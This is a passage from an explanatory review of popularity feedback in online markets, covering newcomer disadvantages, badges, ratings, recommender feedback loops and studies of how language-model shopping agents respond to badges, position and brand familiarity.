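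Some of this advantage depends on merit, however. Among workers who had all done a job, detailed evaluations improved prospects more than coarse ones, so employers were responding to information about the work. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, note that public reviews help strong performers find more work and keep weak ones from finding it. The unfairness arises earlier, when a capable worker cannot get the first job that would produce a review. Comparing hired and unhired workers also does not show by itself how much of the hired workers' gain came at the expense of other applicants.

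Ahmed and colleagues measured how much the lack of a job history disadvantages freelancers. They created four profiles of data-entry freelancers, two with a job history and two without, and applied to each of 703 jobs with all four. For each job, one randomly chosen application in each pair asked for the full advertised pay, and the other asked for 80% of it.

| Profile | Callback rate at full pay | Callback rate at 80% of the pay |
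|---|---|---|
| With a job history | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| Without a job history | 3.4% | 5.3% |

A newcomer who asked for a fifth less was about as likely to get a reply as an experienced worker who asked for full pay. The experiment measured replies rather than hires. It also used only two profiles of each kind, so small differences between the profiles could explain some of the gap between newcomers and experienced workers. The evidence for the effect of the lower bid is stronger because the bid was randomised across hundreds of jobs.

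Few newcomers bid low. Among real applications for data-entry jobs, only 17% of those from inexperienced workers asked for less than the budget, and in a survey, many workers said they feared a low bid would make them look incompetent. In a second experiment, with 481 newcomers, adding a sentence saying that the employer would not judge quality by the bid raised the share who bid low from 5.5% to 20.5%. Ahmed and colleagues estimate by simulation that a typical worker would need about 200 applications, costing $270 in fees, to learn from experience how employers respond. Mistaken beliefs about low bids can therefore prolong a disadvantage that newcomers could largely remove by bidding less.

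New sellers of goods are even less likely to succeed. *Entry and Advertising on Digital Platforms* (Jin and Sun, 2025) uses records from a leading Chinese e-commerce site where opening a shop requires a verified identity and a small deposit. Of every 10,000 sellers who registered in 2019, about 5,100 had any visitors within a year and 1,500 made a sale. A year after registering, 43 were in the top tenth of all sellers by monthly revenue, which required sales of only around 1,000 yuan a month.

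Many of these new sellers may have failed because they offered little worth buying, rather than because established sellers crowded them out. Jin and Sun therefore looked at searches in which a shopper clicked on products from both new and established sellers. Shoppers were more likely to buy from the new seller, and new sellers' customers returned fewer goods and came back more often. Among otherwise similar searches, a purchase was 3% more likely when the shopper looked at a new seller in place of an established one. Yet new sellers appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the sets of products that shoppers clicked on during a search.

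This suggests that shoppers see too few newcomers, but nobody randomised which sellers they saw. Shoppers may click on an unknown shop only when its product looks unusually good, so the newcomers who attract no clicks could be worse than those in the data. Jin and Sun also could not observe the search ranking, so they cannot tell whether the site or shoppers' habits kept new sellers out of view.

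### Badges, bestseller lists and rounded stars

A site can also give an item an advantage through a label, without changing its rank. Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht (2024), in *The Value of Platform Endorsement*, analyse a 27-day experiment from 2019 in which a large freelance marketplace randomly divided 598,772 users into two groups. Both groups saw services ranked by the same algorithm, but one also saw an endorsement badge on some of them. The site chose these services with a formula that included price, average rating and number of completed orders, so past success helped a service qualify. About 1.2% of the services users saw were eligible, and each page of search results showed at most one badge.

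The group that could see badges placed 38% more orders for endorsed services than the group that could not. This is the most reliable estimate because it compares all users in the groups to which they were originally assigned. About a third of the badge group never came across an eligible service. Among users in both groups who did, the badge raised orders for endorsed services by 41%.

These users also placed 2.2% more orders for services without a badge. Such services made up nearly all of the site's sales, so they received two thirds of the additional orders. Bairathi and colleagues think the badge made people expect better quality across the whole site. In support of this, users who had seen a badge in one category later browsed and bought more in other categories where they saw none. But services in the same row of search results as the badge, or in the row directly above or below, lost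 clicks and orders, and services priced within $5 of the endorsed one gained nothing.

The gain for services without a badge is less certain than the gain for those with one. It is not statistically significant when the comparison includes all users. Among users who came across an eligible service, those in the badge group had browsed slightly more before the experiment, so Bairathi and colleagues reweighted the data to make the groups comparable.

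These figures imply that the badge raised the endorsed services' share of orders from about 2.5% to 3.5%. That is a large gain for those freelancers, but it barely changes the overall distribution of sales. The experiment also tests only half of the feedback loop, because it shows that a badge brings orders but not whether those orders helped a service keep its badge. In *One Badge, Many Winners*, a shorter account of the research, Bairathi and colleagues add that the long-run effects on prices, quality and new sellers remain unknown, and that paid badges could work very differently.

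Paid prominence had a different effect on a large job site. *How Do Intermediaries Shape Labor Market Efficiency?* (Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman, 2025) reports an experiment with 465,000 employers in which advertising moved workers with a premium membership to the top of the search results. Employers paid more attention to these workers, but overall hiring fell by 0.9%, so directing attention to some workers does not always increase total hiring.

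The effect of a bestseller list is harder to measure, because a book has to sell well to get on it. The economist Alan Sorensen addressed this problem in *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety* (2007), a study of weekly hardcover fiction sales. The New York Times list appears some time after the sales it reports, and it has accidentally left out books that sold enough to qualify. Sorensen used the delay and the omissions to separate the effect of being listed from the sales that put a book on the list. He found that being listed increased sales modestly for the average book and much more for first-time authors. Shops also tend to display listed books more prominently, so the estimate combines the decisions of readers and booksellers. It provides little evidence about books that never come near the list.

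Rounding creates similar accidental differences in star ratings. The review site Yelp rounded each restaurant's average to the nearest half star, so an average of 3.24 appeared as three stars and one of 3.26 as three and a half. In *Learning from the Crowd* (2012), Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder compared restaurants on either side of these thresholds, using data on whether tables were still available to reserve. An extra half star made a restaurant sell out 19 percentage points more often, an increase of 49%. The effect was larger where diners had less information from other sources.

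Restaurants could submit fake reviews to push themselves over a threshold, which would bias the comparison, but Anderson and Magruder found no evidence that this affected their results. A more important limit is that having more customers does not raise a restaurant's average score, and may lower it if service suffers. The effect of the extra half star therefore shows how strongly people respond to a displayed score, but the feedback from more customers to a higher score may be weak or absent.

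### Influence between listeners on Spotify

People also learn what is popular from each other, without a chart. Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg studied this on Spotify in *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected* (2025). Spotify users could follow one another and see each other's public playlists. The researchers asked whether an artist's presence in one user's playlist led that user's followers to add the artist too, even when the artist did not match their earlier taste.

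Friends tend to like the same music, so two of them may discover the same artist separately. To allow for this, Arvidsson and colleagues matched every user exposed to an artist with unexposed users who had similar tastes and activity. They measured taste by the mix of 300 musical styles in each user's playlists. The data cover 1,521 artists and 15.6 million exposures in 2016. The table, based on counts in the study's supplement, shows how often exposed users added the artist within a week.

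| Match between artist and listener's taste | Listener's taste overlap with the people they follow | Listeners who added the artist, per 100,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 25 |
| Low | Strong | 33 |
| High | Weak | 106 |
| High | Strong | 248 |

Only about one exposure in 860 was followed by an addition, and only about one addition in nine involved an artist who was a poor match for the listener's earlier taste. These rates don't measure the effect of influence, since some of these listeners would have found the artist anyway.

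According to Linköping University (2025), where the research took place, matched comparisons show that people with similar tastes influence each other more, while people with different tastes introduce each other to more unfamiliar artists. An artist is therefore most likely to spread beyond the expected audience between people whose tastes partly overlap. The evidence that this can shape whole markets comes from a computer simulation based on the measured influence, not from observation. The simulation produced unexpected hits in networks of partly similar listeners, but not in networks of only very similar or only very different listeners.

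The estimates depend on playlists being a good record of taste. If two friends went to the same concert, both might add the band afterwards, and matching on earlier playlists would not account for the concert. Arvidsson and colleagues also left out the 250 most popular artists, partly because they wanted to study how new music spreads. The average effect was smaller when they included the most established artists, perhaps because most listeners already know the stars and have decided whether they like them. Because the main results leave out the most popular artists, they provide little evidence about the artists who receive most of the plays.

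### Comparing the effects

The measured advantages vary widely. An endorsement badge raised orders by about 40%, an extra half star made restaurants sell out about 50% more often, and a job history raised callbacks by about 50%. In the earlier Kickstarter experiment, a single donation raised a project's chance of attracting another donor by about 80%. A random order on AliExpress made very little difference.

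These percentages can't be used to rank the markets by the strength of their feedback, because the advantages were not comparable. A badge makes one service stand out on a page, but a T-shirt with a single sale is still hard to notice among thousands. The outcomes also differ, since a callback is much easier to get than a contract. But a signal generally seems to matter more when people have little other information. The bestseller list most helped unknown authors, and the extra half star most helped restaurants that diners knew less about.

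The effect on inequality depends on who receives the advantage and whether it compounds. A badge widens the gap if it goes to the bestselling service and narrows it if it goes to a newcomer. If each month's 40% gain builds on the last, sales multiply by about 7.5 in six months, but if the gain disappears with the badge, sales return to their old level. A 27-day experiment is too short to show which would happen.

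The Music Lab results do not show what share of the inequality in real markets comes from feedback. The Gini coefficient in that experiment was more than twice as high with a sorted list as among independent listeners, but all 48 songs were free, unfamiliar and equally new. On a real site, prices, advertising budgets and arrival dates differ, and quality probably varies more than it did among songs that the researchers had screened. These differences can make sales unequal without any feedback, so the same amount of feedback would account for a smaller share of the total inequality. However, feedback could also be stronger in real markets, as Salganik and colleagues expect.

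The Gini coefficient becomes unreliable in a market like Patreon. For a power law with an exponent α above 2, it equals 1/(2α − 3), which gives 0.59 for the Twitter/X creators above the starting amount and approaches 1 as α falls to 2. The estimates for YouTube and Instagram are below 2, where the theoretical average income is infinite and the coefficient in a sample tends to rise towards 1 as the sample grows. A comparison with 48 songs would then depend partly on how many creators the researchers included.

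To measure the contribution of feedback directly, a site would have to run separate copies of its market. Hiding the counts from half of its users would not be enough, because both halves would still buy from the same sellers, and the choices of people who saw the counts would still determine the ranking everyone else used.

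## Popularity bias in systems that learn from their own recommendations

If a site chooses what to show with software that learns from clicks, feedback continues even when the site hides popularity counts and no user knows what others chose. Such a recommender estimates what people like from their earlier clicks and uses the estimate to pick the next items. But people can click only on items they see, so each estimate partly reflects what the recommender showed earlier.

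### One cycle of learning from clicks

Suppose 10% of the people who see song A click on it, and so do 10% of the people who see song B. The site happens to show A to 900 visitors and B to the other 100.

| Measure | Song A | Song B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 90 | 10 |
| Clicks per 100 visitors to the site | 9 | 1 |
| Clicks per 100 people who saw the song | 10 | 10 |

A model that estimates appeal from clicks, in total or per visitor, will rate A nine times as high as B. Dividing by all visitors treats the 900 people who never saw B as if they had rejected it. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this exposure bias. A missing click may mean that a user did not want the item, or only that the site never showed it.

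How often each song is shown next depends on how the site turns its estimates into recommendations. If it shows songs in proportion to their clicks, A gets about 900 of the next 1,000 showings, and the accidental lead lasts as it would in Pólya's urn. If it shows them in proportion to the square of their clicks, A gets about 988. If it always shows the song with the higher estimate, B gets no showings and no clicks. Even retraining every night can't reveal the mistake then, because all the new data are about A.

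Dividing an item's clicks by the number of times it was shown avoids the error here, just as a conversion rate does for downloads. On a real page, people may still overlook items near the bottom, so engineers also reweight clicks by how visible each item was.

### What counts as popularity bias

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to show popular items more often than users' tastes justify. For example, if 60% of listeners prefer song A and 40% prefer song B, a site that shows A to 90% of listeners has popularity bias, but one that shows it to 60% does not.

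Personalisation removes the bias here if the site has enough data to identify the listeners who prefer B. Otherwise, the most accurate policy is to show A to everyone. That gives 60% of listeners their favourite, while showing A to a random 60% and B to the rest does so for only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A recommender with little data about its users will therefore default to popular items even if its designers want only accurate predictions.

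A new song may get few recommendations because nobody has had a chance to click on it, a separate problem that engineers call the cold-start problem. Showing the song a few hundred times would largely solve this, whereas popularity bias can hold back an old song that has been shown thousands of times.

### Simulations of repeated retraining

Researchers first studied this loop mainly with simulated users, whose true tastes they could know. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt gave 100 simulated users a choice of items, adding ten new ones every round. Each user weighed an item's appeal against its position in the list, and would choose the tenth item over the first only if it was more than six times as appealing.

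One study compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that had complete information about every user's tastes. When the recommenders trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the effect faded. When they retrained every round, the choices became steadily more alike, with no matching gain in how much users liked what they got. Users whose choices had moved closest to those of similar users tended to benefit least.

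Greater similarity between users did not always mean greater inequality between items. Matrix factorisation, which finds hidden patterns in past choices, made users about as similar to each other as matching items to users by their attributes did, but it concentrated consumption on fewer items.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the site MovieLens. In each of 20 rounds, an algorithm recommended films, simulated users picked from their lists, and the algorithm retrained on the enlarged data. With all three algorithms they tried, the average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the lists together covered fewer films. Women had supplied a quarter of the ratings, and their recorded tastes moved closer to those of the whole user base,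 which was mostly male.

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, describes other simulations in which the loop amplified popularity bias. But the simulated MovieLens users chose films only by their position in the list, so they never rejected a popular film for not suiting their tastes. That rules out most of the self-correction that van de Rijt found among people. The users in Chaney and colleagues' simulation took their own tastes into account, which makes the result more convincing, although the strength of the position effect was still an assumption.

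### Accurate predictions that drive creators away

Attention can also become more concentrated when a recommender predicts tastes perfectly. De Pasquale and colleagues show this with an invented platform of three creators and three groups of users. The table gives the value of each creator's work to each group.

| User group | Number of users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
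| Group 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the platform shows each user the best match, Creator 1 gets 95% of the attention and Creator 2 gets 5%. This matches users' tastes exactly, so there is no popularity bias. But the model assumes that creators tend to leave if they get less than about 10% of the attention, so Creator 2 has only a 0.5% chance of staying. Once Creator 2 leaves, the best remaining option for Group 3 is worth 0.2 instead of 0.9, and every later click goes to Creator 1.

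The outcome depends heavily on the assumed threshold. A creator with 15% of the attention would have a better than 99% chance of staying. The example shows that accurate recommendations can destroy variety, but not how often they do.

Users can also leave the platform. In another simulation that De Pasquale and colleagues describe, the platform finds something to recommend to 50% of one group and 40% of another in each round. Those who get nothing leave, and newcomers join each group in proportion to its current size. The groups start almost equal in size, but after 20 rounds the group served less well makes up about 11% of users. A recommender that learns only from the remaining users will then underestimate demand for what the departed users liked.

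### Popular items also have higher ratings

On sites with star ratings, popular items often have the additional advantage that high scores are concentrated on them. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in ratings from Goodreads, MovieLens, Yelp and Google's local business reviews in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*. To test how it affects recommendations, they changed the top ratings of the most popular items to the lowest possible score without changing the number of ratings. A recommender trained on the altered data spread its recommendations over more items but predicted users' choices less well.

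The recommender was therefore responding to the scores of popular items as well as to how much data it had about them. The test does not show that those scores were undeserved, since good films may attract both more viewers and better ratings.

Mansoury and colleagues then tried a milder correction, replacing each rating with its percentile among all ratings of the same item. For one algorithm on the MovieLens data, this increased the number of different films recommended by 48% and reduced accuracy by 7.6%. For another algorithm on Google's reviews, it increased the number of businesses recommended by 17% and reduced accuracy by only 1.2%.

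However, the correction discards information about quality. If everyone who rates one film gives it five stars, and the same number of people all give another film one star, the two films' percentiles are identical. The small loss of accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the test data come from people an earlier recommender may have influenced. Chaney and colleagues point out that such data favour algorithms that resemble the earlier one. MovieLens itself recommended films by a method of this kind.

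### Recommenders built on language models

The same problem is more severe in newer, generative recommenders. These give each item a code made of several symbols and train a language model to predict the code of the item a customer will choose next. In *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested three leading systems on Amazon data for musical instruments, art supplies and video games. One system, LC-Rec, made 24,212 recommendations of items in the most popular 20% and only 560 of all other items.

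Yin and colleagues trace the bias to the way these models learn. When a customer buys an item, training raises the probability of that item's code and lowers the probability of the alternatives. A rarely bought item's probability is therefore lowered slightly many times and raised only a few times. The errors multiply as the model generates a code. If it overstates the odds of the popular option by a factor of 1.5 at each of four symbols, the rare item's odds end up about five times too low. In theory, the increases and decreases should balance when the model's probabilities match what customers buy, so this mechanism need not cause bias, but it can when data on rare items are scarce.

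Customers buy popular items more often, so the 98% share for head items does not by itself measure popularity bias. Yin and colleagues designed a modified system that gave 38% of its recommendations to tail items, and across the three datasets it predicted the next purchase only about 7% less often than LC-Rec did. Much of the original imbalance therefore contributed little to accuracy.

Larger language models reduced the bias but did not remove it. When the model behind LC-Rec grew from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, the average popularity of the items it recommended fell by a third. When the right item was a tail item, the share of cases in which it appeared among the top ten suggestions rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. The rate for all items was still far higher, at 11.7%.

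### More variety for each shopper, less in the market

The best-known field evidence is Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar's *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2019), a randomised experiment with more than a million users of a large North American retailer's website. It tested collaborative filters, which produce lists such as "customers who bought this also bought". Sales were spread less evenly across products in the group that saw these recommendations than in the group that saw none, and the effect was larger when the filter learned from purchases rather than page views.

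Niche products sold more with the recommendations, but popular products gained even more, so the niche products lost market share. Individual shoppers could also buy a wider range of products while sales across the shop became more concentrated, because the recommendations led many people to the same unfamiliar products.

A small example shows how this can happen. Five readers each like a different genre and buy three books in it, so 15 titles sell one copy each. A recommender leads each reader to replace one of their three books with the same bestselling thriller. Every reader now reads two genres instead of one, but the thriller accounts for a third of all sales, and five other titles sell no copies. The Gini coefficient for the 16 titles rises from 0.06 to 0.48.

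These results apply to collaborative filters and may not hold for other designs. Chaney and colleagues' simulation suggests that matching items to users by their attributes spreads sales more evenly. The experiment also compares shoppers with and without recommendations over a limited time, so it does not measure the effect of retraining a recommender on its own results for years.

### How shopping agents choose

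Some people now let a language model shop for them, so the model responds to the page's popularity signals. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose one of eight products. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. The table shows how each change would affect a product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The row for reviews is derived from their published estimates.

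| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

Position also affected the models' choices, although they could read all eight listings. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product from the middle of the top row as from the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 chose more often from the left column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose more often from the right. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the effect remained when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. Most models in the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues showed no position effect, so it seems to depend on the task.

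The estimates for review counts suggest that this signal alone would not cause lock-in. The odds that a model chooses a product rise in proportion to its number of reviews raised to a power, which is 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.74 for GPT-4.1. In Pólya's urn the power is 1. If every purchase added one review and nothing else changed, any power below 1 would eventually bring two equally good products to equal sales, no matter which led at first. Real differences between products would still grow. If a model's odds of choosing one product were 10% higher when both had the same number of reviews, that product would end up with 18% to 44% more sales, depending on the model.

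A badge can do more harm if the shop always gives it to the current bestseller, because it then favors the product that is already ahead, as a top slot does. The "Overall Pick" badge multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose a product by 2.2, and the odds for Gemini 2.5 Flash by 6.7. The larger effect could keep a badged product ahead of a rival that the model would otherwise choose 85% of the time.

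Other tests support the finding that language models respond strongly to such signals. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that changing prices, ratings and product order in a system called ABxLab caused large, predictable shifts in what models chose. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), phrases such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced the accuracy of models' shopping choices by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points. When models judged academic papers, mentioning "12k+ GitHub stars", a measure of how many programmers have bookmarked a paper's code, reduced accuracy by 8 to 25.5 points. The models in these tests included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

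More recent models may be less easily swayed. Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general benchmark departed less from their independent choices when shown a list sorted by popularity (a rank correlation of −0.85). But updates can have arbitrary effects. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model's choices shifted from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top, and sales in Allouah and colleagues' shop moved between products that had not changed.

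### Known and unknown brands

A language model can favour a popular brand without seeing any sales figures, because the brand appeared in its training text. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) explains that models recall names in proportion to how often they appear there, and recall rare names poorly. By itself, this would make recommendations even more concentrated than the brands' actual sizes. Recommendations would be less concentrated if a model treated all the brands it recognised in a category as equally good candidates.

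In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity Sonar 80 questions about what to buy in Italy, covering insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured each brand's popularity by how often people searched for its name on Google. When the models could search the web, brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

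Web search did not reduce this advantage. With or without it, a brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in about 0.9 more answers per hundred. This may be because the model writes its own search query. In travel, GPT-5.5's first query already included 45% of the most popular brands that the model went on to mention, compared with 7% of the least popular.

A short description of the buyer reduced the advantage by 9% to 18%, depending on the description, though the smallest reduction could be due to chance. This fits the idea that a recommender relies more on popularity when it has less information about the user.

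Popular brands may appear more often because they are better or easier to buy. Monaco and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which the three models and DeepSeek V3.2 ranked five product pages, and changed only the names on one of them. The page had an average rank of 3.21 under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one. It also ranked 0.19 positions higher under a less popular real brand that did not make the product than under an invented brand. A very popular brand did no better than this less popular one. Being a real brand therefore helped, which disadvantages newcomers, but the advantage did not grow with the brand's fame.

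*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports a much stronger preference in a test with one real brand and nine invented ones selling identical products. The real brand had an advantage index of 10, where 1 means no preference. With ten options, an index of 10 means it won every time. The preference was probably stronger because the products differed only in name, while the pages in Monaco and colleagues' experiment described different products.

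It is unclear whether new sellers can make up for an unfamiliar name with better product descriptions. Monaco and colleagues found that rewriting a page without changing its facts improved its rank by only 0.02 positions. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, an AI system that could see competitors' sales rewrote one product's description. This raised the product's market share by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, though three quarters of the individual rewrites had no significant effect. The system could change which features the description emphasised, which gave it more freedom than Monaco and colleagues' rewrites, which had to preserve every fact.

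Models do not always recommend the market leader. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) compares the brand that models name first in each of 42 categories with the one they pick when they have to choose from their own recommendations. The two differed in 26 categories. For example, models named Nike, Chrome and WhatsApp first but picked Brooks, Firefox and Signal. Most of the brands they picked were smaller and had a specialist following. But the models largely agreed with one another, and the most common pick in a category typically received over 60% of the choices. If many people followed this advice, sales could become as concentrated as before, with a different brand in the lead.

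## Whether the best items are surfaced, and what users gain or lose

Many sites use popularity rankings because they expect good items to rise to the top. Whether this happens depends partly on what "good" means.

### What "best" can mean

Suppose 1,000 people who cannot see each other's choices each try one of four songs.

| Measure | Song A | Song B | Song C | Song D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who try it | 500 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
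| Downloads | 150 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Independent quality (share of all downloads) | 43% | 29% | 23% | 6% |
| Conversion rate | 30% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Critics' average score out of 10 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Chance that a certain bluegrass fan downloads it after hearing it | 10% | 20% | 30% | 90% |

Each song is the best by a different standard. Song A has the highest independent quality, but only because its title leads half of the listeners to try it. The conversion rate removes that advantage, and by that measure B is best. However, the conversion rate depends on who tries the song. If only bluegrass fans tried song D, its conversion rate might be close to 90%, and it would look like the best song on the site. Critics prefer C, perhaps for its originality, which may not matter to someone who wants music to run to. Bluegrass fans should get D, but a site that shows everyone the same list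 cannot recommend it only to them.

Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026), in *Beyond the Stars*, deliberately created a similar conflict. They wrote two celebrity quizzes, one for people over 50 and one for people under 30, and paid participants for correct answers. In a pretest, older people earned an average of £4.00 on their own quiz and £2.38 on the other, while younger people earned £3.89 on theirs and £2.46 on the other. With equal numbers in each group, the older people's quiz is better on average by about ten pence. But if everyone took it, they would earn an average of £3.23, compared with about £3.95 if everyone took the quiz written for their age group.

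### What other people's choices are worth

When there are too many items to try them all, a popularity ranking lets people benefit from what earlier users tried. Analytis, Stojic and colleagues (2017) simulated this in *Diversity of preferences can increase collective welfare in sequential exploration problems*, with 1,000 shoppers who choose in turn from 100 items. Trying an item has a fixed cost and reveals its exact worth. Shoppers start with the most popular item, work down the list, and take the first one worth more than a set threshold.

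Suppose the items' values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one of the simulated markets, each trial subtracts 0.125 from a shopper's payoff, and shoppers accept the first item they try that is worth at least 0.78. About 22% of items meet this threshold, so the first shopper tries 4.6 of them on average and chooses one worth about 1.35, for a payoff of 0.78 after subtracting the trials. If everyone has the same tastes, each later shopper tries the first one's choice and accepts it, for a payoff of about 1.23.

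Following the crowd therefore saves each later shopper a great deal of search and raises their net gain by more than half. But nobody after the first shopper tries anything new, so all the information in the ranking comes from one person. The best of 100 such items is worth about 2.5 on average, and later shoppers find it only if the first happens to come across it.

Hendricks, Sorensen and Wiseman, in *Observational Learning and Demand for Search Goods*, model buyers who can see how often others bought a product but not what else those people considered. In the model, buyers always end up ignoring bad products, but they may end up ignoring good ones too. People who try a popular bad product reject it, so its lead shrinks, but if nobody tries a good product, buyers can't learn that it is good. Hendricks and colleagues tested the model's predictions on the Music Lab data.

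In practice, the benefits of learning from other people's purchases can outweigh the mistakes it causes. *An empirical study of observational learning* finds that such learning benefited listeners, the makers of high-quality music and the platform in an online music market where prices depended on demand. It estimates that if prices had been fixed, as is usual in the industry, listeners would have had less reason to experiment and would have been worse off, although the platform could have expected more revenue.

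### How much reliance on popularity is too much

Users benefit from the information in a popularity ranking only if they follow it, but some must choose independently to correct its errors. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, use a simple model to look for the best balance. Each of the model's 1,000 items has an independent quality drawn at random between 0 and 1. With probability β, a user follows popularity and picks an item with probability proportional to 1 ÷ rank^α. Otherwise, the user picks an item with probability proportional to its quality.

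When β is 0, each item's share of choices is proportional to its quality. The average quality of the chosen items is then the average of q² divided by the average of q, or (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3. When β is 1, quality has no influence on which items lead, so the average is 1/2, the same as for items picked at random.

Between these extremes, the result depends on α, which measures how strongly users who follow popularity concentrate on the top of the list. The table shows where their choices go. The last column gives the average quality of those choices if the list were ordered from best to worst.

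| α | Share that goes to first place | Share that goes to the top ten | Average quality with a perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 13% | 39% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 61% | 94% | 0.995 |

At α = 0, users who "follow popularity" choose at random, so they only lower the average quality of the items chosen. At α = 1, they can do much better than the 0.67 that users achieve by choosing in proportion to quality, as long as the items are ranked in roughly the right order. The ranking stays that way only if enough other users choose by quality.

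In the 2017 simulations, when α was 1, average quality was highest with about 40% of choices following popularity. In the published version (Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018), the best level was about 30%, possibly because the simulations ran for 100 million choices instead of one million. The results also differ for α = 3, where a little reliance on popularity still helped in the earlier version but no reliance was best in the later one. The exact percentage is therefore less reliable than the general result that moderate reliance on popularity helps only when users look some way down the list.

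A stronger focus on the top prevents the list from getting into perfect order, though it would be nearly ideal if the list were already in that order. If α is 2 and 40% of choices follow popularity, the item in first place gets 61% of these, or 24% of all choices, however bad it is. Users who choose by quality spread their choices over 1,000 items, so they give the best item only about 0.12% of all choices. An item that gets ahead by luck in the first few dozen choices can therefore stay ahead. At α = 1, luck can still decide the first few places, but first place gets only about 5% of all choices. Most users who follow popularity then choose from below the top ten, where a better item can overtake a worse one much more easily.

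Ciampaglia and colleagues also compared every pair of items to measure how well the whole popularity order matched the quality order. Any reliance on popularity worsened this match, even where it raised average quality. With no reliance on popularity, the order eventually becomes perfect, so adding popularity cannot improve it. Average quality can still rise because it depends mainly on the items people choose most.

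Suppose three songs have qualities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. If listeners choose in proportion to quality, the songs' shares are 43%, 38% and 19%, and the average quality of the songs chosen is 0.77. If a popularity ranking changes the shares to 35%, 60% and 5%, that average rises to 0.82. Listeners are better off because fewer of them pick the worst song, but the best song has lost first place to the second best.

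Users in the model who choose by quality already know the quality of all 1,000 items, which would take real people a very long time to find out. Because the model leaves out this search time, it probably understates how useful popularity rankings are. But everyone in the model also agrees about quality, which makes popularity a better guide than it would be for people with different tastes.

### When tastes differ

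A popularity ranking can be more useful when people's tastes differ slightly. Analytis and colleagues also simulated items whose value was partly the same for everyone and partly personal. Shoppers did best on average when personal taste accounted for about 20% of the variation in value. Some of them disliked the leading item and looked further, and their choices moved better items up the list for later shoppers. When value was entirely personal, the ranking contained no useful information, and shoppers did no better than by searching at random.

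Janssen and Mauring (2025), in *Dual Learning*, find a similar benefit in a model of a platform that learns from what people inspect and buy. When tastes differ more, people search more for themselves, and the platform learns more about its products.

A single ranking becomes less useful as tastes diverge. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, define an item's value to a person as (1 − ρ) × quality + ρ × fit. Quality is the same for everyone, while fit is personal and independent of quality. Suppose both follow the same normal distribution, any number of people can have the same item, and there are many items. A perfectly accurate public ranking by quality provides a fraction (1 − ρ) ÷ √((1 − ρ)² + ρ²) of the benefit of perfect personal recommendations. The fraction is 97% when ρ is 0.2, 71% when it is 0.5, and 24% when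 it is 0.8. A real popularity ranking would do worse, because it measures quality imperfectly.

A public ranking may not help users on average when supply is scarce. If a town has 100 holiday flats and 100 visitors, and each visitor takes one flat, the ranking only changes who gets the good ones. Personal recommendations can still help, because two visitors may each prefer the flat that the other would have taken. But when Besbes and colleagues let sellers set prices, sellers captured essentially all of that gain unless there were more items than buyers.

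### An experiment with shared and opposing tastes

Bohren and colleagues ran an online experiment with 2,279 people in the United States to test how ratings affect people with similar or different tastes. Each participant could keep £2.50 and count zeros, or give up £1.70 of it to take one of two ten-question quizzes, labelled only Blue and Yellow, that paid 45 pence per correct answer. Of those who took a quiz, 97% then rated it from one to five stars.

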